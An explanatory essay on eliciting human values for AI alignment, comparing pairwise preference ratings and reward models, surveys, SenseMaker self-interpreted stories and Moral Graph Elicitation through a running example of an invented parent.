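# Eliciting Human Values for AI from Stories Rather than Ratings

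## What do ratings, surveys and stories each record?

Companies that build AI assistants try to make them behave in ways that people would endorse, which researchers call value alignment. To do this, they need to know what people value, and any procedure for getting people to reveal it is called elicitation. Developers mostly use ratings, in which a person reads two answers that a language model has written to the same prompt and says which is better. Social scientists have long used surveys. In a third approach, which is much rarer in AI, people tell a story from their own lives and say what it shows about what matters to them.

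*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) splits aligning a model with human values into three tasks: eliciting values from people, combining what different people said into a specification, and training a model on that specification. A specification is an explicit statement or data structure that sets out how the model should behave and that a developer can turn into a training objective. It helps to keep the tasks separate because a method can be good at eliciting values and poor at combining them, or the reverse.

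An invented participant, Ruth, can serve as an example for each method. She has a 14-year-old daughter and a 10-year-old son, and a researcher wants her view on how an assistant should reply to a parent who writes, "my 10-year-old refuses to do his homework".

### Pairwise labels and the reward model

The researcher shows Ruth two answers. Answer A suggests that the parent sit down with the boy and find out what is going on before changing any rules. Answer B recommends a fixed homework time, no screens until the work is done, and no arguing. Ruth picks A. The researcher stores the prompt, the answer she preferred and the answer she rejected as a pairwise label.

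Some interfaces let people mark how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work. The developers still reduced each mark to a win or loss before training on it.

Labels from many people then go into a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Developers usually build one by adding a small final layer to a language model. To connect scores with choices they rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

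P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.5 and answer B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1, so the formula puts the chance that a person prefers A at 1/(1 + exp(-1)), or about 73 percent. A gap of 2 would give 88 percent, and a gap of zero 50 percent. Adding ten to both scores would not change the prediction, because it depends only on the gap.

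Training adjusts the reward model to give higher probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. Ruth's choice of A produces a penalty of 0.31. If she had picked B, the penalty would have been 1.31, and the adjustment would have been larger and in the opposite direction. Once the reward model predicts choices well enough, developers use its scores to train the assistant to give high-scoring answers more often. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

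Ruth's click contributes at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) uses this limit to work out how many comparisons a ranking requires. Ten answers can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so finding the right order among all of them takes at least 22 comparisons.

A comparison label carries at most one bit of information, and many carry much less. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models a rater's limited attention as a multiplier on the true difference between two answers. If raters split evenly, the answers may be equally good, or one may be much better in a way that is hard to notice. Bradley-Terry training gives the two answers nearly equal scores in both cases. In this model, halving the rater's attention roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to tell which answer is better. Xing also examined human votes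 from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and found that the margins did not add up as single scores require, by more than sampling noise could explain.

Ruth's label doesn't record her reason. She may have found answer B harsh, or just liked how A was written. She may think A is right for this boy but wrong for most boys. The label also doesn't show that A is good, since she only had to find it better than B. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating such data as ground truth, because people make these judgments under instructions, in a particular culture and often in a hurry, and two reasonable people may disagree.

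When people disagree, the training run resolves the disagreement without anyone having decided how. If another parent picks B, both labels feed into the same score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling comparisons does not recover a neutral "human preference". The result depends on which comparisons the developers collected and which formula they fitted. So RLHF does combine people's values, but it does so during training, where this is easy to overlook.

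### Survey items and agreement scales

A survey item is a fixed statement, and the respondent marks how far she agrees with it, commonly on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researcher codes the marks as numbers and often averages several items on one theme, so that an unusual reading of one statement affects the result less. Ruth's survey includes the item "An AI assistant should encourage parents to be firm about schoolwork", and she marks 4, "agree".

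That seems to conflict with her label, since answer B was the firm one. A researcher with only these two records might conclude that Ruth is inconsistent or careless.

The main strength of surveys is their fixed wording, because everyone responds to the same thing. Developing that wording takes work. In *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026) built a questionnaire that measures whether users feel that an AI system shares their values, rather than what those values are. They began with 1,429 items from earlier questionnaires and replaced particular tasks, such as driving or writing, with "this task", and a doctor or a colleague with a generic human. They then cut the list to 274 items, used expert judgments to reduce it to 106, and kept 13 after 607 people tried the items on a range of scenarios. A separate sample of 259 people confirmed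 that the items measure two distinct things.

The particulars were deliberately removed so that the items would work for any system. But Ruth would need those particulars to say when a parent should be firm.

People can also agree with the same statement but mean different things by it. Klingefjord and colleagues make this criticism of Collective Constitutional AI, an Anthropic project in which members of the public proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. The resulting statements included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice." Some of these look like policies and some like vague hopes, and a vote in favor leaves the voter's underlying value unclear. Ruth's 4 is ambiguous in the same way, because "firm" might mean a regular bedtime or a confiscated tablet.

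### Stories with self-interpretation

A story, in the sense that matters here, is a short first-person account of something that happened to the teller. The researcher asks Ruth about a time when schoolwork turned into a fight. Her invented story goes like this:

> Last winter he stopped doing his maths. I told him no tablet until it was finished, which had always worked with his sister, and we had four evenings of shouting. On the fifth I sat down next to him and it came out that he'd been ill the week they started fractions, hadn't understood a thing since, and would rather lose the tablet than admit it.

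The researcher then asks what the story shows about what matters to her. Ruth replies that being firm is fine when a child is dawdling, but that her son has to be able to tell her when he is stuck. In this second step, self-interpretation, the teller rather than a researcher or an algorithm says what the story means. People can interpret their stories in their own words, as Ruth does, or by placing a dot inside a triangle with a concept at each corner, as in the SenseMaker software. Klingefjord and colleagues instead have a chatbot interview people and draft a short description of a value, called a values card.

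Ruth's two answers no longer conflict. She agreed with the survey item because she was thinking of her daughter, and she picked answer A because the prompt was about a ten-year-old who might be hiding something. Her view has a condition, which neither her survey rating of 4 nor her choice of A could record.

The story also has gaps. It doesn't say whether answer A or answer B is better, so somebody has to work out what it implies for the assistant's reply, and may get that wrong. It covers only the winter Ruth chose to talk about. It also has no number attached, so if a second parent told a story about a piano lesson, there would be no common scale for comparing the two. Plain text may not solve the problem of representing values either. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which argues for richer models of value, lists unstructured text with utility functions and preference orderings among the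 formats that make it hard to separate lasting values from passing preferences.

### Preferences, rules and values

Ruth has now given the researcher several kinds of information. "A over B" is a preference, a ranking of two options. "No tablet until it's finished" is a rule, which prescribes an action. Her remark that her son must be able to tell her when he is stuck looks more like a value.

Klingefjord and colleagues take their definition of values from the philosopher Charles Taylor, for whom they are criteria that people use in choosing and that are "not merely instrumental". Their example is someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a dear friend. She wants a place that is open and that allows the intimacy she cares about in a friendship. Only the second criterion is a value, because she wants to honor that intimacy for its own sake. Whether Ruth's wish to know that her son is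 stuck counts as a value depends on her reason for it. The wish is instrumental if she only wants the homework done faster, but it is a value if she cares about his being able to confide in her. Her story better fits the second reason, and a follow-up question could settle it.

The definition also rules out one-word values. For a prompt about abortion, the same paper contrasts "Freedom" with a real participant's criterion, which is whether the assistant can help the person find actions that affirm her autonomy. A developer can check an answer against that criterion far more easily than against the single word.

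Hegemann and colleagues use the term differently. They follow a tradition in psychology that defines values as guiding principles that hold across situations, and goals as what those principles become in a particular task. By that definition, Ruth's remark might count as a goal that serves a broader value such as care. The definition affects the choice of method, because a questionnaire suits principles that hold everywhere, while a story suits criteria that apply only in certain circumstances.

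### Should developers treat preferences as values?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues against the dominant "preferentist" approach to alignment, which assumes that preferences adequately represent human values and that an aligned system is one that satisfies them.

Their central objection is that a preference is a thin concept, since it ranks one option above another without recording why. People construct their preferences out of reasons and values, and a developer who doesn't know these cannot tell how a preference will carry over to a new case. Suppose the boy in the prompt understands fractions and is playing games all evening. Ruth may now pick answer B, even though she still cares about the same things. A reward model with only her earlier label has no basis for predicting this change.

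Another objection is that giving every answer a single score assumes people can always trade their values against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. She may be unable to rank the two, which is different from finding them equally good, and Bradley-Terry scores cannot represent that difference. The problem also arises outside thought experiments. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites a study in which about half of the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference do not allow.

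They also deny that the labels mostly record the raters' own preferences. Developers ask raters which answer is more helpful, or less harmful, and the raters judge against that standard. This makes RLHF look somewhat better than its usual description, since developers are already using it to try to teach a model some standards of conduct. But it also gives whoever writes the instructions a large say in which values end up in the data.

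I̶n̶ all this, the authors do not reject reward models outright.

They accept that a single score works well enough in narrow settings where people readily trade one consideration against another, such as buying groceries, planning travel and solving maths homework. That covers an assistant that does the boy's fractions, but probably not one that advises his mother.

There is still a good, mostly practical case for preference labels. Judging two answers is far easier than writing a good one, as Lambert notes, so nearly anyone can do it. Labels from different people have the same form, so a developer can pool them or measure how often raters disagree. Most importantly, a label concerns text that a model produced. Ruth's click applies directly to answers A and B, but someone has to infer how her story applies to them. Li discusses the well-documented gap between what people say they prefer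 and what they do, which is a concern for survey answers and stories at least as much as for labels.

Cost used to be the easiest part of this case, but it is now less clear. Lambert puts a human label at $1 to more than $10, and a label from an AI model at less than a cent. A developer who only wants cheap comparisons no longer needs Ruth. Lambert adds that AI labels have not fully replaced human ones and tend to carry systematic biases, so developers still have a reason to ask people. But if human time is now the expensive part, a single click may not be the best use of it.

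### What alignment papers mean by "values"

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, an August 2026 review by Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, tried to determine how common it is for researchers to treat preferences as values. The team started with four highly cited papers and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by citation count, discarded those that mention value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two team members then read each paper and answered a fixed set of questions about it.

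By their count, 79 percent of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82 percent used preferences as a stand-in for values, and about 91 percent did not identify any specific group whose values the AI should follow.

Most papers do not report how many people did the rating. The review gives two figures that both support this but are inconsistent with each other. It finds that only 29 of the 94 papers stated a number, and also that 77 percent of the papers with human raters did not. If those 29 papers were the remaining 23 percent, about 126 papers would have used human raters, which is more than the review covers. The papers that did state a number usually had fewer than 100 raters.

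About 3 percent of the papers had "thick" descriptions of value, which the review defines as descriptive and situated in a social context, while 66 percent had "thin" ones. Ruth's story would count as thick. The 3 percent figure is unreliable, because it amounts to about three of 94 papers and the annotators agreed on the thick-or-thin question only 52.8 percent of the time. The sample also leans towards work on preferences, because three of the four seed papers have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, and papers that cite them are likely to use the same methods. Even so, thick descriptions were rare in the best-known work up to 2024. Smart and colleagues suggest that anthropology may have the most evidence on human values of any field, and they find that alignment researchers have so far ignored it.

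## How do people turn their own stories into data?

Anthropologists usually learn what people care about by spending a long time among them and interpreting what they hear. Few developers could do that with a thousand parents. SenseMaker, the most developed method in which people interpret their own stories, is meant to provide some of the same understanding from many people quickly. Its users call it "distributed ethnography".

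Dave Snowden, who designed SenseMaker, had worked at IBM on knowledge management, the study of how organizations keep and share what their staff know. In a 2023 interview on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, he traced part of the design to a project for DARPA, the US military's research agency. For that project, he needed to stop people who entered reports from guessing which result their superiors wanted. His company, the Cynefin Company (formerly Cognitive Edge), sells SenseMaker as an online service.

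### From a prompt to a set of marks

*Making Sense of Complexity* (Van der Merwe et al., 2019) explains the method step by step for researchers. The method starts with an open prompt, which should invite both good and bad experiences and be hard to answer with a platitude. "What matters to you as a parent?" would fail because a parent could just answer "my children's happiness." The prompt Ruth answered, about a time when schoolwork turned into a fight, would also fail because it asks only for bad experiences. A better prompt would ask about a time when helping with schoolwork left her encouraged or discouraged.

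Ruth tells her story and gives it a title, such as "Four evenings over fractions". Choosing a title makes her decide what the story was about, and researchers later use it to find the story. She then answers questions about the story by placing marks on a screen or a sheet of paper.

A dyad is a slider between two opposites, often too much of something and too little of it. Ruth's might run from "the parent was too lenient" to "the parent was too strict". If she sets it 70 percent of the way from lenient to strict, the software stores 70 percent for strict and 30 percent for lenient.

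For a triad, she places her dot in the triangle.

Stones are named markers that the teller arranges on a canvas that usually has two axes. Ruth could place "me", "my son" and "his teacher" according to how much each knew about the problem and how much each could have done about it. The software stores two coordinates for every stone.

The last questions are multiple-choice. They ask about the teller, such as her age, and about the story, such as how she feels about it. She can also ask the researchers not to share the story itself. In 2019 she had to trust them to honor that request, because the software let anyone with a project's access code read the stories marked confidential.

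### How a dot becomes three numbers

Suppose Ruth's triad reads "What mattered in this story was...", and its corners are labelled "consistency", "trust" and "learning". She puts her dot well towards trust and a little nearer to learning than to consistency.

Wherever a dot falls in a triangle with equal sides, its distances from the three sides add up to the triangle's height. So each corner can have a number:

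number for a corner = 100 × (distance from the dot to the opposite side) / (height of the triangle)

If the triangle is 10 centimeters high and Ruth's dot is 6 centimeters from the side opposite trust, trust gets 60. The dot is 2.5 centimeters from the side opposite learning and 1.5 from the side opposite consistency, so those corners get 25 and 15. The three numbers sum to 100. A dot on the trust corner would give 100, 0 and 0, and a dot in the center would give 33.3 for each.

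The numbers measure only relative importance. A parent who cared intensely about all three concepts and a parent who cared mildly about all three would both put the dot in the center. A parent who found all three irrelevant might do so too, unless the form offered another option. *The Triple-S Project SenseMaker® Experience* (Casella, Magara and colleagues, 2014) reproduces the forms for a water project. These forms defined the center as an equal balance and included a "no answer" box for questions that didn't fit the story.

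Because the total is fixed, Ruth cannot give trust ten more points without taking ten from the other corners. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that this builds negative correlations into the data. If a researcher finds that parents who stress trust put less weight on consistency, the fixed total may be the only reason. It also complicates averaging many people's dots.

Ruth thinks firmness suits a dawdling child but not a stuck one, and a single dot can't show that condition. If she also told a story about her daughter dawdling, she would probably put that dot nearer to consistency, and the gap between the two dots would be a sign that her view depends on the situation. Someone would still have to read both stories to learn what it depends on.

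### Balanced and ambiguous labels

The three corners of Ruth's triad are all good things. Snowden insists that the labels be either all positive or all negative. In The Cynefin Company's *Whose voice?* (2013), he argues that people can tell from an ordinary survey question which answer the researcher hopes for, and then either give it to be kind or use it to their own advantage. If the corners were "trust", "learning" and "shouting", Ruth would know that a good parent is expected to put the dot away from "shouting".

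His example on the podcast was staff feedback on managers. After each dealing with a manager, an employee places a dot among the labels "altruistic", "assertive" and "analytical". Employees can't write anything rude, but a manager can still learn from seeing that none of fifty dots is near "altruistic". Whether balanced labels reduce bias is a separate question that needs to be tested.

The labels are also deliberately vague. "Trust" could mean that the boy trusts Ruth or that Ruth trusts the boy. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, this ambiguity makes people stop and use their own judgment instead of answering by reflex. It also lets researchers start without a hypothesis. In The Cynefin Company's *Describe don't evaluate* (2015), Snowden argues that a rating made for one purpose stops being useful when the purpose changes, while people can use an abstract description to answer questions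 that nobody had thought of when it was recorded.

The usual complaint about surveys seems to apply here too, since "trust" is no clearer than "firm" was in Ruth's survey item. The defense of SenseMaker is that every dot is linked to a story, so a researcher can check what the teller had in mind. That is a good defense as long as someone reads the stories.

### From the pattern back to the stories

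The researcher first plots everyone's answers to one triad as dots in a single triangle and looks for clusters, empty areas and stray dots. She can then filter the dots by the multiple-choice answers, for instance to see whether parents of teenagers answered differently from parents of younger children. After that, she reads the stories in a cluster to find out what produced it. The Cynefin Company recommends this order because people who start with the stories tend to seize on the first ones that match what they already believed.

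The search for patterns can be quite informal. Cognitive Edge's *one way to approach sensemaking* describes how four people spent about two days analyzing the data from the water project. They looked for patterns that seemed strong, odd or relevant, picked five topics per country, took screenshots and exported the stories behind each pattern.

A form with ten triads and ten multiple-choice questions allows a hundred plots, and anyone who looks through all of them will see some striking clusters that arose by chance. Van der Merwe and colleagues ask researchers to test each hunch, either against the answers to other questions or by reading the stories more closely. They also recommend taking the patterns back to the participants in a workshop. Participants can correct a misreading there, but people are also good at finding explanations for even accidental patterns.

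The last step is to act on the stories, and Snowden's standard question is what would produce "more stories like these" and fewer like those. This question suits a school or a hospital, whose managers can try a small change and then collect more stories. A developer deciding how an assistant should answer a parent would need to adapt the question first.

### Syrian refugees in Lebanon

*Implementation of a SenseMaker® research project among Syrian refugees in Lebanon* (Bakhache, Michael and colleagues, 2017) shows how much data the method can collect. The researchers wanted to know why refugee families marry off daughters under 18. In 2016, 12 interviewers with four days of training used iPads to collect 1,422 stories from 1,346 people in Beirut, Tripoli and the Beqaa Valley over seven weeks. Participants chose one of three prompts about the lives of Syrian girls in Lebanon, recorded a story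 aloud and then marked the triads, dyads and stones. Interviews lasted about 25 to 30 minutes.

The team asked no direct questions about child marriage, yet participants marked 23 percent of the stories as being about it and another 17 percent as mentioning it. The team takes this as a sign that open prompts can bring out a sensitive subject without pushing people towards it. That may be right, but the sample also made the subject likely to come up. The team had deliberately recruited married girls and men married to Syrian girls, and according to the paper's table, these groups told 425 of the 1,422 stories, or 30 percent.

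People had more trouble placing the stones than telling their stories. In a pilot with 28 people, many didn't understand the stones. They used every stone, even those unrelated to their story, or placed a stone along one axis and ignored the other. The team had to train interviewers to take people through each stone in three steps.

Participants also tended to push their answers to the extremes. If everyone picks a corner, a triad becomes a multiple-choice question with three options. The interviewers learned to explain that participants could also answer in between.

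To save time, interviewers also asked no follow-up questions, so the stories were short and less rich than those from ordinary in-depth interviews. The team suggests going back later to interview some of the tellers in depth. When someone was uneasy about being recorded, the interviewer listened to the story and then recorded a retelling in his or her own voice. When the paper came out, nobody knew how often this had happened, because finding out required listening to all 1,422 recordings, which nobody had done.

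Because the marks produced numbers at once, the team planned to transcribe and translate only the stories behind interesting patterns. This saved a lot of money, and SenseMaker itself took up only about a tenth of the budget. But it also meant that no analyst had heard the stories behind most of the vague labels. Bakhache and colleagues believe traditional methods would have been slower and more expensive, though they base this on experience and did not run a comparison.

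### What the numbers can support

Van der Merwe and colleagues consider SenseMaker suitable for exploring how concepts relate to each other, but not for measurement or for inferring causes. They call the quantitative results "indicative at best". They deserve credit for stating these limits, since several of them have a commercial interest in the tool. Snowden founded the company that sells it, Zhen Goh works there, and three other authors sell advice on using it. Their abstract still oversells the tool, saying that it lets researchers "measure beyond what they know".

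Ruth gave trust 60, but another parent could give it the same score while reading the word differently and thinking of a much less serious quarrel, so there is no guarantee that the two scores are equal. A developer could reasonably use such data to discover considerations that no one on the team had thought of, but it would be a mistake to claim from it that parents value trust four times as much as consistency.

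The method also needs many stories. Van der Merwe and colleagues cite advice to collect at least 200 for a basic level of confidence. For the Lebanon study, the company recommended at least 300 per location so that researchers could split the stories into subgroups of 50 or more.

Snowden acknowledges that the labels on a triad's corners come from the researcher's theory. If Ruth most wanted an evening without shouting, she can't show that on a triangle labelled consistency, trust and learning, though she might mention it in her story. The researcher therefore still influences how people interpret their own stories, but at an earlier stage, when someone writes the labels. Testing the labels on members of the group helps, and van der Merwe and colleagues consider this essential.

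### A method tested and rejected

Most published accounts of SenseMaker come from people who liked it. An evaluator complained on The Cynefin Company's own blog that there was little documentation of actual use and too many stories in which somebody had a problem, applied the method and a miracle happened. This makes the paper by Casella and colleagues, subtitled "a method tested and rejected", unusually valuable.

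The IRC International Water and Sanitation Centre in The Hague ran Triple-S, a project to improve rural water supply. In 2011 and 2012 the project tried using SenseMaker to track whether water users were becoming more satisfied and whether officials and aid workers were changing their approach. Its staff gathered 1,256 stories in Ghana and around 600 in Uganda, and looked for more among water professionals at international meetings.

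Villagers were mostly glad to talk, partly because they hoped someone would fix the pump, but professionals were not. In Uganda, the project offered a smartphone raffle and sent weekly reminders to a network of over 150 organizations, but received only two stories. A booth at a conference in Kampala collected 109, at about €166 each. That is many times Lambert's estimate for a human preference label, although a staffed video booth is an expensive way to collect stories and a story contains far more than a label.

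The analysis was a bigger disappointment. Project staff and their partners found that the patterns confirmed what they already knew, and two further rounds of analysis in 2012 didn't change their minds. Single stories sometimes had more effect than the patterns. At a workshop in Ghana, officials took offense at a story about a borehole sited in a cemetery, until people from that region confirmed it. According to the paper, "not a single decision" within Triple-S came out of the analysis. After 18 months the teams went back to familiar tools such as surveys.

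The project itself caused much of this. It had no proper sampling plan, so nobody could say whom the stories represented. In Ghana it paid collectors by the story, which rewarded haste. Almost 90 percent of the staff involved changed during the pilot. Any of these problems would have damaged a survey too. According to the paper, Cognitive Edge was also to blame for unfinished software, raised expectations and training that explained too late how exploratory analysis differs from the kind the staff were used to.

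Other problems were more closely tied to the method. The staff wanted to measure whether things were getting better, but they had bought a tool for exploration. Its deliberate ambiguity left researchers who were used to ordinary surveys unsure how to interpret what they saw. The team had worded its questions in a way that made comparisons between triads useless. Some labels contained so much project jargon that the dots didn't seem to match the stories.

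Casella and colleagues don't dismiss SenseMaker altogether, and they mention promising results elsewhere. One of them, Irene Guijt, had been the pilot's lead SenseMaker consultant, so their criticism is unlikely to come from a wish to see the method fail. AI developers considering it should probably take the warning seriously because, like Triple-S, they would be collecting stories to make a decision, and they would need to know beforehand which patterns would lead to which decisions.

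### Snowden's proposal for AI training data

Snowden has suggested using self-interpreted stories to train AI. On The Jim Rutt Show, he described a system for reporting problems that employees are afraid to raise, such as harassment or suspected fraud. The employee records what happened and interprets it in SenseMaker, which immediately encrypts the account so that nobody can read it. If many reports form a pattern, the company receives an alert. He said he wanted to build the right training datasets from this kind of human input so that an AI system could trigger the alerts.

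The idea fits his older complaints about AI. In a conference talk, he said that biased training sets produce biased algorithms and that better training sets are critical, according to an attendee's notes on Above and Beyond KM (2021), a knowledge management blog. In the same session he described projects in which children collect stories from their own communities, producing data that people have already given meaning. HappySignals' *IT Complexity, Change, and AI*, a software vendor's write-up of a conversation with him, mentions a related plan to build datasets from past shifts to give early warning of new ones.

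A SenseMaker record is convenient as training data because it pairs a text with numbers supplied by the person who lived through the events. A developer could train a model to predict 60, 25 and 15 from Ruth's story. Such a model would estimate how tellers see their own experiences rather than score an assistant's answers, which a reward model must do.

Snowden described all this as an aim and did not report a trained model. There seems to be no published report of anyone else training one on SenseMaker stories.

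## How can an AI interviewer turn a person's story into a value for a model?

In SenseMaker, someone has to write the labels before anyone tells a story, so Ruth can only place her dot among concepts that another person chose. An AI interviewer is a language model that questions a participant and bases its follow-up questions on the answers. It can draft a description of what matters to Ruth after she has told her story. The fullest attempt at this is Moral Graph Elicitation. Klingefjord and colleagues developed it at the Meaning Alignment Institute, a small nonprofit, with funding from OpenAI. People talk to a chatbot, which writes a values card for each of them. They then judge which of two cards is wiser in a given context, and software combines their judgments into a network called a moral graph.

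### What a person pays attention to

When Ruth decides what to do about her son's homework, she might watch his face, check the time or wonder what his teacher expects. Klingefjord and colleagues call each of these an attentional policy, a criterion that a person pays attention to when choosing. They take the idea from research that treats a choice as a series of small decisions to keep or discard an option. What a person pays attention to during these decisions shows which criteria she is using.

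The next step is to set aside the merely instrumental criteria, such as whether the boy will finish before dinner. A criterion stays if Ruth considers paying attention to it part of living well, which makes it a "constitutive" attentional policy. "Whether he can tell me he's lost" would probably qualify. A value is a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice.

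The test draws on Charles Taylor's idea that people use values as a language for evaluating their options, calling one noble and another mundane. The paper describes the line between intrinsic and instrumental as a bit vague. Ruth, for example, may want her son to confide in her partly because it would spare her another four evenings of shouting. The chatbot applies the test, and the paper gives no figures on how often it gets the answer right.

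Still, the definition is useful because it separates values that share a name. The paper has three cards for honesty. The first is about attending to the limits of your evidence, another is about how a listener might misunderstand you, and another is about whether your words feel true to you. "I value honesty" would cover all three. The definition is also unusually exact for the field, since most of the alignment papers that Smart and colleagues reviewed didn't define values at all.

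### How the chatbot asks

Participants in the trial picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old behave when he sits at his computer instead of doing his homework. In the third, a user asks what weapons the January 6 rioters used at the US Capitol. Participants then wrote what ChatGPT should consider in its reply.

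People tend to begin with advice, a rule or a slogan. The chatbot, a version of GPT-4 with special instructions, has four strategies for turning these into attentional policies. Suppose Ruth writes, "Don't punish him until you know what's going on."

- **Similar choices.** The chatbot usually starts by asking what she pays attention to when she makes choices of this kind.
- **Underlying good.** If she just repeats her rule, it can ask what good thing the rule is there to protect.
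- **Her own history.** If she can't answer, it can ask for a time when she lived by this value. Ruth would now tell the story about the tablet and the fractions.
- **Role models.** If no story comes to mind, it can ask about somebody she admires and what that person would pay attention to.

So the personal story is a fallback, and a participant who can describe her own criteria may never tell one. The story also has a smaller role than in SenseMaker, where researchers keep going back to it. Here it helps the chatbot find the attentional policies. Only the card goes on to the next stage, although an auditor can trace it back to the conversations behind it.

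### Ruth's values card

Once the chatbot has enough attentional policies and has checked that they are constitutive, a separate prompt turns them into a card. Each card has a title, an instruction to ChatGPT and a list of things to attend to. Ruth's might look like this:

> **Safe to Be Stuck**
>
> ChatGPT should help parents notice when a child is struggling and make it easy for him to say so.
>
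> - SIGNS that a child is avoiding work because he can't do it
> - MOMENTS when he could admit this without being punished
> - QUESTIONS that let him explain what he missed
> - TRUST that grows when a parent listens before making rules

Ruth can ask for changes until she is satisfied. She might object to the last line, since she has nothing against rules for a dawdling child.

A developer could use this card to choose between the two answers Ruth rated earlier. It supports answer A, which suggests finding out what is going on, for a reason that would also apply to other replies. But the card leaves out her daughter, for whom the rule about the tablet worked well. That half of Ruth's view would need another card or a different context. The card also describes how a parent should behave, and an assistant that can't see the boy's face may need to behave differently. Klingefjord and colleagues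 acknowledge that the best values for a person and for a language model may differ.

Ruth may never see this exact card. The software first compares its attentional policies with those on earlier participants' cards. If GPT-4 judges that an earlier card expresses the same value, the chatbot shows Ruth the earlier card instead and asks how well it represents her. Two cards match only if people following either one would pay attention to exactly the same things. Even with this strict standard, merging reduced the cards of nearly 500 people to 85 values, or between five and six people per card on average. In the end, 95 percent of participants said that the merged card represented them well. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is easy to accept a well-phrased card that is close to one's own view.

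### When is one value wiser than another?

A model with 85 cards still needs a way to choose which one to use. Klingefjord and colleagues reject having participants vote because people in different circumstances need different values and because people learn. They write that averaging would mean choosing "the fat middle of wisdom".

Instead, they ask which value is wiser. By their definition, a person considers a new value wiser than an old one in some context if she no longer needs the old one there once she has learned to choose by the new one. This can happen because the new value makes clear what was important about the old one, which Taylor calls an epistemic gain. It can also happen because the new value balances the old one against other concerns, an idea from the philosopher Ruth Chang. *Full-Stack Alignment* illustrates this balancing with honesty and tact, which often conflict.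 Respect for the person one is talking to is more comprehensive than either, since it explains when each should take priority.

This definition is hard to apply during an online task, so GPT-4 writes a short fictional "transition story" in which a narrator moves from one value to another. It first works out what both values are really about, then what the narrator came to understand about the old value, and then how each attentional policy changed. The participant reads the story beside the two cards and answers "yes", "no" or "not sure" to whether the narrator became wiser. Each participant judges three stories, which the software picks for their closeness to the participant's own value. If a majority agrees that the narrator became wiser, the software draws an arrow from the old value to the new one and attaches the context.

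The paper's main example comes from the homework question. One card, "Inspiring Discipline", directs ChatGPT to role models, strategies and the sense of achievement that comes from disciplined action. The other, "Igniting Curiosity", directs it to moments when someone's eyes light up with interest. Participants agreed that, in the context "When motivation is an issue", moving from discipline to curiosity was a gain in wisdom. They saw no such gain in moving between curiosity and a card about a healthy family environment. The paper calls that move a shift in focus, because the person has decided that a different thing matters.

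The transition story is weak support for the discipline arrow. The narrator used to stick to routines and felt exhausted, then got talking to a friend about astronomy and spent hours reading about it without needing discipline. This story is about an adult with a hobby, while the original question was about a boy who won't do his homework. The narrator also states the lesson, so a participant who answers "yes" may only be agreeing that the narrator sounds wiser. Yet the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, an October 2023 report on the same trial, describes the result as broad agreement that igniting a child's curiosity is wiser than just disciplining the child.

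One could easily write an equally moving story for the opposite view, about someone who dropped every hobby after a week until she learned some discipline. A fair test would show each version to half of the participants. Klingefjord and colleagues report no such test, though they list the problem as a limitation and call for more work on how much a convincing story can sway people.

### Ranking the values with PageRank

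To find the winning values in each context, the researchers use PageRank, the algorithm Google's founders invented to rank web pages. A web page ranks highly if other highly ranked pages link to it. Similarly, a card ranks highly if arrows lead to it from other highly ranked cards.

The calculation can be pictured as a reader moving through the graph. At each card, the reader follows an arrow with 85 percent probability, the usual setting, and otherwise jumps to a random card. If a card has no outgoing arrows, the reader always jumps. A card's score is the share of time the reader spends on it.

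Take a graph of three cards, all in the context "When motivation is an issue". One arrow leads from Inspiring Discipline to Igniting Curiosity. Suppose that participants also judged Ruth's card, Safe to Be Stuck, to be wiser than Igniting Curiosity, which adds a second arrow. If t is the share of time that random jumps contribute to each card, then:

Inspiring Discipline = t

Igniting Curiosity = t + 0.85 × t = 1.85t

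Safe to Be Stuck = t + 0.85 × 1.85t = 2.57t

The three shares have to add up to 1, so t is about 0.184. Discipline gets 18 percent, curiosity 34 percent and Ruth's card 47 percent.

Counting arrows would leave curiosity and Ruth's card tied at one each. PageRank ranks Ruth's card higher because it beat a card that had itself beaten another. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to recruiting for an unusual job. An employer would do better to ask everyone for the best person they know, and then follow the referrals, than to have everyone vote on the candidates.

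This reasoning assumes that judgments of wisdom carry over from one arrow to the next. Nobody in the example compared Ruth's card with Inspiring Discipline, and Ruth prefers firmness for a child who is just dawdling. The paper's evidence for the assumption covers only a single arrow.

The ranking also depends on which transition stories GPT-4 writes. Without the story that led to Ruth's card, the card would have no incoming arrow, and its share would drop from 47 to 26 percent, level with discipline, even though nobody had judged it worse than another card. This could easily happen in practice, because 85 cards form 3,570 possible pairs, while 500 people judging three stories each produce at most 1,500 judgments. Many of those pairs would make no sense to compare, but GPT-4 determines which ones do.

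### The trial with 500 Americans

The researchers recruited 500 people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and matched them to the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes. The chatbot helped 97 percent of them produce a values card, including people who began with slogans such as "Abortion is murder".

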